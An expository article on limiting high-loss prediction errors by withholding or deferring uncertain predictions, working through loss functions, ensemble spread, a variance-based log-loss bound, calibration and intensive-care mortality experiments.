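# Limiting high-loss prediction errors by withholding or deferring uncertain predictions

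## Predictions, uncertainty and loss

A predictive model takes an input, such as a patient's vital signs and blood results, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. Many models can also return a score for how uncertain the prediction is. A system built around the model can use this score to withhold some predictions or to defer, which means passing the input to a doctor or another model to decide. The aim is to keep people from acting on the worst prediction errors. Researchers often test this approach in hospital settings. For example, *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) presents a model that uses chest X-rays and health records to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, as a step towards deferring uncertain cases for clinical review.

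Suppose such a model gives an intensive-care patient a 3% risk of death. The ward therefore moves the patient to a bed with less monitoring, and the patient dies. Whether the model's own uncertainty could have warned the ward depends partly on whether the 3% was right. If it was, about three in every hundred patients like this one die, and this patient was one of them. If the true risk was nearer 30%, the model had misjudged the patient, and a good uncertainty score might have exposed the error. A single death isn't enough evidence to tell which of the two happened.

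### Three losses

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. We write q for the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred, so q is 0.03 for the patient who died. The 0–1 loss is 0 if the outcome that the model rated most probable occurred, and 1 otherwise. Log loss is −ln q. For events that either happen or do not, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines squared loss, also known as the Brier score, as (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of the event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. This equals (1 − q)².

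| Probability given to the outcome that occurred | 0–1 loss | Log loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.0009 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.16 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 3.507 | 0.941 |

The meaning of "high-loss error" depends on the scoring rule. If a model gives a probability of 0.03 to the outcome that then happens, its squared loss is already close to the maximum of 1. Lowering that probability to 0.001 barely increases the squared loss but roughly doubles the log loss, to 6.9. Log loss has no maximum, and it is infinite if the model gave the outcome no chance at all, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes.

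Log loss and squared loss are both strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes expected loss only by reporting the probability they believe (Waghmare and Ziegel). The 0–1 loss is not strictly proper, because someone who believes 60% can report 97% without increasing their expected loss.

With more than two classes, squared loss can be lower for a wrong classification than for a right one. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, distinguishes a sum form of the loss, which adds the squared errors over all classes, from a mean form, which divides that sum by the number of classes. With two classes, the sum form is double the figure in the table. Ahmadian also repeats a three-class example in which the forecast is 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and the second class occurs. This forecast favours the wrong class, but its sum-form score is 0.520, lower than the 0.653 for another forecast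 that favours the correct class. A system that withholds predictions to avoid high squared loss may therefore keep some misclassifications and discard some correct answers.

### Loss and harm

These numbers don't measure how the prediction affected the patient. For example, the log loss is 3.51 whether or not closer monitoring would have saved the patient.

The connection between loss and the cost of decisions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) assigns a cost c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a missed case. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, then tracks expected cost only at c = 1/2, where both mistakes are equally bad. Equal costs are hard to defend in the paper's example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed case can mean death and a false alarm can mean needless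 treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Average squared loss is proportional to the expected cost averaged evenly over every c from 0 to 1, provided the decision-maker picks the best threshold for each c given the model's probabilities. Log loss weights the same costs by 1/(c(1 − c)), which gives more importance to situations where one mistake is far worse than the other, as is plausibly the case in intensive care.

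Even a model that scores well can cause harm when people act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model separates long from short survivors even better than before. Limiting loss limits only prediction error, so it does not prevent this kind of harm. Similarly, a forecast of death does not show whether the ward should have moved the patient, because that depends on the effect of monitoring.

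### Uncertainty scores

Loss can be calculated only once the outcome is known, but an uncertainty score has to come from the model before then. The simplest score is the top predicted probability, and a lower value means a more doubtful prediction. For the patient with a 3% risk of death, the top probability is 0.97, for survival.

Entropy uses the whole predicted distribution. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times its logarithm, with the sign changed. The entropy is 0.135 for probabilities of 3% and 97%, and 0.693 for two equally likely outcomes, which is the maximum for two outcomes. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) interprets entropy as the expected log loss if the model's probabilities are correct, and credits this interpretation to earlier work in decision theory. For squared loss, the same reasoning gives the variance, p(1 −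 p), which is 0.029 for this patient.

The entropy matches the expected loss only if the model's own probabilities are correct. The ward cares about the conditional risk, which is the expected loss on this particular patient under the true distribution of outcomes. Suppose the model predicts a 3% risk of death. If the true risk is also 3%, the conditional risk in log loss is 0.135, the same as the entropy. If the true risk is 30%, the conditional risk is 1.07, about eight times as much, but the entropy is still 0.135 because it is calculated from the mistaken 3%. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model, and that someone has to check its predictions against real outcomes.

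Differences between several models' predictions can indicate uncertainty that a single prediction doesn't show. Developers can train several networks separately, which makes an ensemble, or train one Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, and sample many versions of it. In *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) used the second method to predict deaths in intensive care. They averaged the sampled models' probabilities to get the prediction and used the variance of those probabilities as the uncertainty score. For more than two classes, Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, average the variance over the classes.

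Mutual information, another score in Ulmer and Cinà's list, also depends on disagreement. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the individual models' entropies. If all the models agree, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. In theory the averages are taken over every model consistent with the data, but in practice they are taken over a finite set. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) treats this set as an approximation to the full distribution.

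Here are the scores for four imaginary patients and five models.

| Patient | The five models' risks of death | Top probability of the average | Entropy of the average | Spread | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.0016 | 0.021 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
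| D | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.08 | 0.180 |

Patients A and B both have a predicted risk of 3%, with the same top probability and entropy. Only their spread and mutual information differ. If the patient who died was like B, the ward could have seen that one model in five predicted an 11% risk. If the patient was like A, none of the scores in the table would have flagged the prediction. Every model gives patient C a 50% risk, so the spread is zero, and a system that withholds predictions based on spread alone would not withhold this one.

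### Two sources of doubt

The difference between C and D is roughly the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more information would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

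People often treat mutual information as the epistemic part of uncertainty and the average of the individual entropies as the aleatoric part. Bickford Smith and colleagues object that both are the model's own estimates, and that either can be badly off when data are limited. Even in very simple models with exact Bayesian calculations, they found that mutual information was often a poor estimate of how much the model's entropy would fall with unlimited new data. The objection seems right for the ward too. Five networks trained on the same records can share a blind spot and make identical predictions about a patient, so their mutual information is zero even though all five predictions are unreliable.

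Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to missing knowledge) also depends on what the hospital measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes that separate completely when a second feature is added to the data. Similarly, uncertainty about a diagnosis that seemed due to chance can turn out to be due to a missing blood test.

Work on withholding predictions tends to use a different division. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relation between inputs and outcomes in some region, from novelty rejection, where an input is too unlike the training data. These categories do not correspond exactly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because ambiguity rejection covers random outcomes and also cases where the model is too simple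 for the pattern. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the latter as epistemic.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A model is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. The teaching page *Proper Scoring Rules* describes a calibrated forecaster: it snows on 90% of the days for which they forecast a 90% chance of snow. For the ward, calibration would mean that 3% of the patients given a 3% risk of death die.

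Calibration is a property of groups, so it guarantees little about individual predictions. A model that gives every patient the ward's average death rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Two calibrated models can also disagree about the same person. *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019) reports on 200 neural networks trained to predict death in hospital. Their calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies, averaged about 0.02. The networks agreed on the best decision for one patient but disagreed sharply for another.

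The reject option dates from Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which gave a machine for reading printed characters a separate channel for rejected characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presented an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

Coverage and selective risk describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system uses the model's own prediction, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) writes c(x) for the probability that the system uses the model's prediction on input x. Coverage is then the average of c(x) over all inputs, and selective risk is the average of loss times c(x), divided by coverage. These definitions apply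 to any kind of prediction, and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses them for forecasts of numerical series.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 patients and gets 50 wrong. The hospital withholds the 200 most uncertain predictions, which include 30 of the errors. Coverage is then 80%, and selective risk under 0–1 loss falls from 5% to 2.5% (20 errors in 800). Selective risk excludes the other 200 patients, so it doesn't measure the quality of the decisions that someone still has to make about them.

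### Three claims that go by the name of bound

A cap on the loss of a single prediction holds whatever the outcome. Squared loss is always capped at 1. For log loss, the cap depends on the forecast. If the forecast risk of death is 3%, the worst possible loss is 3.51, which the ward could have calculated before moving the patient. Ruhe and colleagues derive a similar cap from the spread among sampled models. Such a cap can hold even for a bad model, but it does not measure how likely the worst case is.

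A cap on average loss applies to a group of predictions as a whole. Franc and colleagues study one version, in which the system must keep selective risk below a target while using as many predictions as possible. Individual losses can still be large when the average is low. For example, among patients with a calibrated forecast of 3%, log loss averages 0.135, but three in every hundred have a loss of 3.51.

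One can also cap the probability that a loss exceeds a given size. For those same patients, the chance of a log loss above 1 is 3%. This probability is often closest to what a hospital wants to know, but capping it doesn't limit how large the loss can be when it exceeds that size.

By Markov's inequality, a bound on the average loss also bounds the probability of a high loss. If a loss is never negative and averages at most m, it reaches t with probability at most m/t. For an average of 0.135 and t = 3.5, this bound is just under 4%, and the true probability is 3%. A bound on the probability of a high log loss does not bound the average, because a rare case can be bad enough to make the average arbitrarily high. Squared loss is never above 1, so if the probability of exceeding t is at most δ, the average is at most t + δ.

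A guarantee about an average or a probability also depends on which cases it averages over. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish guarantees that hold on average over all inputs from guarantees that hold for each fixed input, and point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case. A model can keep a ward's average loss under its target by doing well on the many routine patients while failing nearly every time on a rare condition seen in three patients a year.

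## What disagreement among models implies about log loss

Ruhe and colleagues argue that uncertainty can prevent high-loss prediction errors, and they support this with a bound on log loss. The bound depends only on the variance of the probabilities that several sampled models give for the same patient. If that variance is above zero, the bound caps the loss of the prediction, whatever the patient's outcome. Predictions with zero variance have no cap, so the bound does not limit the average loss over all patients or the chance of a large loss among them.

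### From spread to log loss

Suppose several models each estimate a patient's risk of death. The hospital uses their average, m, as its forecast, and v is the spread. Every estimate p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is at most p, and the average of the squares is at most m. The variance is the average of the squares minus m², so

v ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

This is a special case of the Bhatia–Davis inequality (Bhatia and Davis, 2000, *A better bound on the variance*). For numbers between a and b with mean m, the variance is at most (b − m)(m − a). *Jensen-Mercer two-sided bounds for entropy production rate* (2026) proves this in one line, using the fact that between a and b, the curve y² never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. The variance equals this bound only if every number is either a or b, which here means that every model gives a risk of exactly 0 or 1.

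Rearranging the inequality gives m² − m + v ≤ 0, which holds only when m lies between the two roots:

½ − ½√(1 − 4v) ≤ m ≤ ½ + ½√(1 − 4v).

A larger spread therefore restricts the forecast to a narrower range around 50%. With a spread of 0.09, the square root is 0.8, so the forecast must be between 10% and 90%. The spread can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the models give a risk of 0 and half give a risk of 1. The forecast is then exactly 50%.

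Log loss is −ln m if the patient dies and −ln(1 − m) if the patient survives. The range for m is symmetric around ½, so 1 − m lies in the same range, and the same limits apply to both outcomes:

−ln(½ + ½√(1 − 4v)) ≤ log loss ≤ −ln(½ − ½√(1 − 4v)).

(The paper's appendix leaves the minus sign out of its definition of log loss, but the final bound is correct.)

| Spread, v | Standard deviation | Range of the forecast | Lowest possible log loss | Highest possible log loss |
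|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.010 to 0.990 | 0.010 | 4.60 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.042 to 0.958 | 0.043 | 3.18 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The spread alone cannot give tighter limits than these. For example, if nine models give a risk of 0 and a tenth gives a risk of 1, the forecast is 10% and the spread is 0.09. If the patient dies, the log loss is 2.30, which equals the maximum in the table.

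In practice the models are rarely this certain, and the loss falls well inside the limits. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split the uncertainty of an averaged prediction into two parts. For two outcomes, their formula reduces to

m(1 − m) = v + the average of p(1 − p).

The last term measures the uncertainty in each model's own prediction. It can't be negative, which gives another proof that v ≤ m(1 − m). For patient D in the earlier table, whose five models gave risks from 10% to 90%, m(1 − m) is 0.25, of which 0.08 is spread and 0.17 is the models' own uncertainty. The forecast is 50%, so the log loss will be 0.693 whether the patient lives or dies. From the spread alone, we could tell only that it would be between 0.09 and 2.43.

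So the bound is of little use to someone who already has the forecast. Once the ward knows the forecast m, the log loss can take only two values, and the ward can calculate both. For patient B, with four models at 1% and one at 11%, the spread of 0.0016 caps the log loss at 6.44, but the forecast of 3% already caps it at 3.51.

### What the bound assumes

The bound holds for any set of probabilities, even random numbers unrelated to the patient. It does not require calibration, a correct Bayesian posterior, or a patient who resembles those in the training data. Satisfying the bound is therefore no evidence that a model is good.

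The bound requires a fixed range. *Jensen-Mercer two-sided bounds for entropy production rate* also shows that if the mean is known but the range isn't, the variance has no upper limit. A forecast of how many days a patient will stay in hospital therefore has no equivalent bound unless someone sets a maximum stay.

The bound also requires the log loss to be calculated from the average of the same probabilities used to measure the spread. Some developers average the models' logits instead, which are the logarithms of the odds. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as common practice with neural networks. The bound can fail when logits are averaged. Suppose one model gives a 90% risk of death and another gives one in a billion. The spread is 0.2025, so the log loss of the averaged probability can't exceed 1.27. Averaging the logits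 gives a risk of about one in ten thousand, and the log loss is 9.26 if the patient dies.

The variance in the bound is the sum of squared differences from the mean divided by the number of models, but statisticians often divide by one less. If two of five models give a risk of 0 and three give a risk of 1, dividing by four gives a variance of 0.30, and the bound then includes the square root of a negative number.

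A developer can cap log loss more simply by keeping every predicted risk between 2% and 98%. Log loss then never exceeds about 3.91, even when the models agree exactly. This also works with a single model, but it makes forecasts worse for patients whose true risk is below 2%.

### Withholding predictions with high spread

Suppose the hospital withholds every prediction with a spread of 0.09 or more. None of those predictions could have had a log loss above 2.30. The hospital still uses predictions with smaller spreads, including any with zero spread, whose loss has no limit. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any rule that withholds high-spread predictions keeps those with zero spread.

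The inequality also limits the spread when a forecast is confident. If the forecast is 3%, the spread is at most 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, however badly the models have misjudged the patient, so a spread threshold of 0.03 could never have flagged the patient who died after a 3% forecast.

If the hospital cared only about the highest possible loss, it would do better to reverse the rule and use only predictions with a spread of at least 0.09. This would keep every log loss at or below 2.30, but it would also discard every forecast below 10% or above 90%, which are the most useful forecasts a good model makes.

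The lower limit gives some support for withholding, because it is the least log loss that the hospital avoids on each withheld case. At a spread of 0.09 this is a small reduction of 0.105, the loss from assigning 90% probability to an outcome that then occurs. Someone still has to make a decision about the patient, and if a tired doctor does worse than the model, total loss goes up.

For some predictions, the lower limit on the loss is high enough to guarantee that withholding them reduces selective risk, the average loss on the predictions that the hospital still uses. Suppose the average log loss over all patients is 0.25. Withholding a prediction whose loss is certain to be above 0.25 will lower the average for the rest. That certainty requires a spread above about 0.172, or a standard deviation above 0.41, so the models would have to contradict each other almost completely. At lower spreads,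 the effect of withholding depends on how good the confident forecasts are.

Two imaginary wards have 100 patients each. In both wards, every model gives 80 of the patients a 1% risk of death. For the other 20, half the models give 10% and half give 90%, so the average forecast is 50% and the spread is 0.16. Both wards withhold these 20 predictions because their spread is high.

| | Deaths among the 80 | Average log loss before withholding | Average log loss after withholding |
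|---|---|---|---|
| First ward | 0 | 0.147 | 0.010 |
| Second ward | 20 | 1.07 | 1.16 |

In the first ward, withholding removes nearly all the loss. In the second, a quarter of the patients predicted to be safe die, and withholding raises the average loss. The models' outputs are identical in the two wards and every prediction satisfies the bound, so the bound alone does not justify withholding. A hospital also needs evidence that its forecasts match patient outcomes, such as evidence of calibration.

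### Confident errors far from the data

Ruhe and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the bound. Ordinary networks can make very confident predictions about inputs unlike any in their training data, but the paper states that "this is not possible for a BNN" (Bayesian neural network).

The bound shows that when the sampled models disagree strongly, their average prediction can't be extreme. It doesn't rule out confident errors on unfamiliar patients, because the models may not always disagree strongly about them. Whether they do depends on what the networks learn, which an inequality about means and variances can't establish.

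Bayesian networks need the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for networks of useful size, so developers use an approximation. Ruhe and colleagues acknowledge that if the approximation is poor, the network can be wrong with low uncertainty, which contradicts the paper's earlier, unqualified statement that such errors are impossible.

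The concession matters because they used variational inference, an approximation that tends to understate uncertainty. It fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that many quite different settings of the weights can fit the same data, but the usual variational methods explore only the neighbourhood of one of them. The sampled networks are then too similar. Separately trained networks tend to reach different solutions, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that these networks have consistently done better in benchmarks.

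Even an exact posterior wouldn't guarantee disagreement. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a thought experiment with two hypotheses that make different predictions for every input. One generates the data, but only within a limited region. Once the data have ruled out the other, a Bayesian is certain which hypothesis is true, so there is no disagreement even outside that region. Suppose the surviving hypothesis is that the risk of death is 1% for everyone, and the data all come from young adults. The spread for a 90-year-old is then zero, and the bound puts no limit on the loss.

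D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian calculation is possible. Whether uncertainty grew away from the data depended on the network's design, and with several common designs uncertainty did not reflect where the data were. So the caveat about poor approximations is correct, but the problem can also occur when the calculation is exact.

### Squared loss and shared errors

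For squared loss, spread has an exact relation to error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that

squared loss of the average = average squared loss of the models − spread.

To derive it, let y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and write each model's error p − y as (p − m) + (m − y). Squaring this and averaging over the models gives v + (m − y)². The cross term disappears because the differences p − m average to zero.

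| Patient and outcome | Average squared loss of the five models | Spread | Squared loss of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B dies | 0.9425 | 0.0016 | 0.9409 |
| B survives | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 |
| D, either outcome | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Averaging helps because, by the identity, the averaged prediction's log loss is never higher than the models' mean log loss, and the improvement equals the spread. For patient B the improvement is tiny, because all five models are wrong in much the same way if the patient dies.

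Squared loss can't be negative, so the models' average squared loss is at least as large as the spread. A high spread therefore proves that some of the models are wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that models that agree can still all be wrong, and that networks with a strong shared bias will agree even on inputs outside the training set.

They used this result to choose training data for five networks learning a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. At each step, the researchers took the input with the largest spread in predictions out of 800 random candidates and added its correct value to the training set. The networks learned significantly better than with randomly chosen examples. High spread is a much better reason to ask for a label than low spread is to trust a forecast, because when models disagree, the label is sure to correct at least one of them.

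Models' shared errors can make up a large part of their total error. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies AI models that simulate how people in different countries respond to questions, and finds that 58% of the variance in their errors is common to all the simulators. Averaging the simulators' estimates can't remove this shared part, which also doesn't show up as disagreement among them. Disagreement identified invalid estimates better when they were differences between groups than when they were absolute levels, as one would expect if much of the shared error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another.

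Log loss has no equally simple identity. Wood and colleagues show that averaging the models' probabilities still never gives a higher log loss than the average of the models' log losses, but the size of the improvement depends on the outcome. For patient B, averaging reduces log loss by 0.62 if the patient dies and by only 0.0009 if the patient survives. The spread is the same in both cases, so the ward can't use it to predict how much averaging will help. Wood and colleagues also show that averaging the models' logits instead gives an improvement that doesn't depend on the outcome, but the cap from Ruhe and colleagues doesn't hold for that kind of average.

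### Wrong classifications and harm

The cap on log loss does not limit 0–1 loss. With two outcomes, a classification is wrong when the model gave less than 50% to the outcome that occurred, which means a log loss above 0.693. In the table, the upper limit never falls below 0.693 and the lower limit never rises above it, so no amount of spread rules out either a wrong or a correct classification. As the spread approaches its maximum, the cap on log loss approaches its lowest value and the forecast approaches 50% for each outcome.

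Averaging can even produce a wrong classification when most of the models are right. Suppose three models give a 60% risk of death, two give 10%, and the patient dies. Three of the five models classified the patient correctly, but the average is 40%, so the combined classification is wrong. If the patient had survived, averaging would have corrected the error of the three models. Wood and colleagues prove that for 0–1 loss, under any rule for combining models, the benefit of combining depends on the true outcome, so it can't be calculated from the models' disagreement alone.

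The cap also doesn't limit harm, which depends on what people do with the forecast. Suppose the ward moves patients to less monitoring when their forecast risk is below 10%. Any prediction with a spread above 0.09 has a forecast above 10%, so withholding it doesn't prevent a transfer. Every transfer, including any mistaken one that harms a patient, comes from a prediction with a spread of 0.09 or less.

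### The intensive-care experiment

Ruhe and colleagues accepted that the bound wasn't enough and tested their method on real patients. Withholding predictions based on their spread can work if confident predictions turn out to be right in practice, even though the bound doesn't guarantee it.

They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to predict whether patients would die during their hospital stay. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and used 25 clinical features, such as blood pressure, potassium and age. They trained it on 36,944 intensive-care stays and kept another 9,237 for testing.

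When the test cases were sorted by spread, the most uncertain 20% contributed about 20 times as much log loss as the most certain 20%. Among the most certain 20%, the model almost perfectly separated patients who died from those who survived. On these data, withholding the high-spread predictions would have left the remaining predictions with a lower average loss than the full set. This is evidence about average loss on patients similar to those in the training set, and it does not limit the loss on any single patient.

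It's less clear that disagreement among the models explains the result. Extreme forecasts must have low spread, so sorting by spread partly sorts patients by how extreme their forecasts are. If the forecasts are correct, a patient with a 0.5% risk has an expected log loss of 0.031, and a patient with a 50% risk has one of 0.693, about 22 times as much. A ratio near 20 could therefore arise even if the spread added no information beyond the forecast. When the researchers plotted forecasts against spread, the points formed a moon shape, with extreme forecasts only at low spread. The inequality guarantees that pattern for any set of models, though the researchers saw it as matching their intuition.

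They also trained a separate model by gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, and sorted its predictions by the Bayesian network's spread. The loss again rose steeply towards the predictions with the largest spread. The bound can't explain this, because the boosted model's forecast isn't an average of the sampled networks' forecasts. They say the reason remains unclear. One plausible explanation is that some patients are easy for any reasonable model to predict, and the spread was low for those patients.

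The researchers also compared how well the spread and the output of a plain network detect classification errors, using two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The precision-recall area for errors depends on what share of the flagged cases are errors as the system flags more cases.

| Score | AUROC | Precision-recall area for errors |
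|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network's spread | 83.7 | 32.6 |
| Plain network's output | 79.7 | 37.7 |

The spread did better on AUROC but worse on the area under the precision-recall curve. When errors are rare, the precision-recall area usually matters more on a busy ward, because it falls when doctors have to check many correct predictions to find each mistake. The comparison is imperfect, since two networks can make different mistakes and the precision-recall area depends on how common mistakes are. A cleaner test would keep the predictions fixed and change only the score that ranks them.

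In simulations, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, compared ranking cases by the entropy of the averaged prediction with ranking them by the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the models' predictions, a measure of disagreement that has the same formula as the mutual information score. If reviewers could check 10% of cases, ranking by disagreement alone caught between 13 and 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking by entropy. A case can rank high on disagreement even when the averaged prediction is confident and correct. In a closely related mathematical model, they proved that the extra information about errors in the models' scatter shrinks in proportion to one over the number of models. Adding models makes the scatter easier to measure but makes the average less sensitive to it. The simulations show that a system can measure disagreement well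 and still send reviewers to the wrong cases, but they used artificial data with errors of a convenient form, so the size of the gap between the two rankings may not carry over to a hospital.

The last part of the 2019 experiment tested the model on unfamiliar patients. The researchers left 7,821 newborns out of training, replaced features that obviously differed, such as age and weight, with averages from the training data, and then gave the newborns to the model. Its uncertainty was about 230% higher on average than for familiar patients. When they left out an ethnic minority instead, the increase was 130%. The spread distinguished newborns from familiar patients with an AUROC of 75.9, while the plain network's output scored 49.8, no better than chance.

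This was the best evidence in the paper that a Bayesian network can detect patients unlike those it was trained on. But an AUROC of 75.9 means that in about a quarter of random pairings of a newborn with a familiar patient, the familiar patient had the higher spread. The researchers also reported only the model's uncertainty about newborns, not its losses on them.

A rise in spread does not show that disagreement supplied information missing from the individual networks. Abe and colleagues found that both an ensemble's spread and its individual networks' uncertainty were higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the spread was almost the same for both groups. Results on intensive-care data were also less encouraging for unfamiliar patients, including those in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical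 tabular data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) and *Trust Issues* (2020).

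## Estimating expected loss from the predicted probabilities

Spread measures disagreement among several models, but a single forecast also implies an estimate of its own expected loss. Suppose a model gives a patient a 95% chance of survival. The log loss is 0.051 if the patient survives and 2.996 if they die. The estimated expected loss is the forecast's entropy, 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.20. This is an estimate of the average loss and doesn't limit the loss on any single prediction.

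*Predictive Self-Entropy in Dirichlet Universal Coding* (2026) calls this estimate self-entropy because it averages the possible losses, weighted by the forecast's own probabilities. The paper also explains it through data compression, where log loss is the length of the code needed to record the outcome and self-entropy is the length expected beforehand if the forecast is right.

### When the forecast is wrong

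Suppose that only 80% of the patients with a 95% predicted chance of survival survive. Their log loss averages 0.8 × 0.051 + 0.2 × 2.996 = 0.64, more than three times the model's estimate of 0.20.

A formula gives the size of the gap for any proper loss. Let p be the predicted probability of survival, and let y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Then the loss is

H(p) + (y − p)H′(p),

where H(p) is the expected loss if p is correct and H′(p) is the slope of H at p. The slope equals the loss if the patient survives minus the loss if the patient dies. If the true probability of survival is p*, then y averages p*, so

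expected loss = H(p) + (p* − p)H′(p).

If a model predicts a probability p for an event whose true probability is q, its expected loss is H(p) + (q − p)H′(p), where H(p) is the expected loss when q = p. For log loss, H is the entropy and H′(p) = ln((1 − p)/p). With p = 0.95 and q = 0.80, the expected loss is 0.1985 + (−0.15)(−2.944) = 0.640. The same formula works for squared loss, where H(p) = p(1 − p), and for 0–1 loss, where H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

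| Loss | Model's estimate, H(p) | Correction, (p* − p)H′(p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.199 | 0.442 | 0.640 |
| Squared loss | 0.048 | 0.135 | 0.183 |
| 0–1 loss | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The correction is positive here because the model is overconfident. If 99% of these patients survived, the correction would be negative, and the log loss would average 0.08 instead of the estimated 0.20.

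Estimates of expected log loss are especially sensitive to errors in very confident forecasts. With squared loss, a forecast that is off by one percentage point makes the estimate wrong by at most 0.01. With log loss, the effect of the same error grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%. For example, a forecast of 99.9% gives an estimated log loss of 0.008, but if the true probability is 98.9%, the expected loss is 0.077.

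The expected loss of 0.64 can also be split in another way. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) splits expected loss into the entropy of the true distribution and a divergence between the truth and the forecast, which are 0.50 and 0.14 in the example. Even a perfect forecast of 80% would have an average log loss of 0.50, so a better model could reduce the loss by at most 0.14. The 0.44 in the table is instead the amount by which the loss estimated from the model's forecast falls short of its expected loss. A hospital that has only the forecast can't calculate the 0.14 or the 0.44, because both depend on p*.

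*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, under certain assumptions, the entropy of a model's predicted probabilities is the best estimate of its expected loss based on those probabilities, though the probabilities can be wrong.

### What calibration adds

A hospital can estimate the average loss correctly without knowing p* for each patient. If the model is calibrated, 95% of the patients it gives a 95% chance of survival will survive. Across this group, p* − p averages zero, so the correction does too, and the average loss is H(0.95) for whichever proper loss the hospital uses.

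Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, identify estimating expected loss as one of two main reasons to want calibration. They borrow a comparison with fair insurance, in which an insurer that charges the estimated loss as its premium neither gains nor loses in the long run. They also prove a converse for events with two outcomes. A model is calibrated if it gives only finitely many different probabilities and its loss estimates are right on average for every weighting of false alarms against missed cases.

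Real models are only roughly calibrated. Derr and colleagues show that the error in the estimated average loss is at most the calibration error times a constant that depends on how large the loss can be. Log loss has no such constant unless the developer keeps the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

Wisconsin schools used a system to predict which pupils would graduate on time. The graduation rates did not match the predicted probabilities, but pupils in the "high risk" category did graduate less often than the others. The school authorities could therefore use the categories to decide whom to help, but they couldn't assume that losses calculated from the probabilities would be right.

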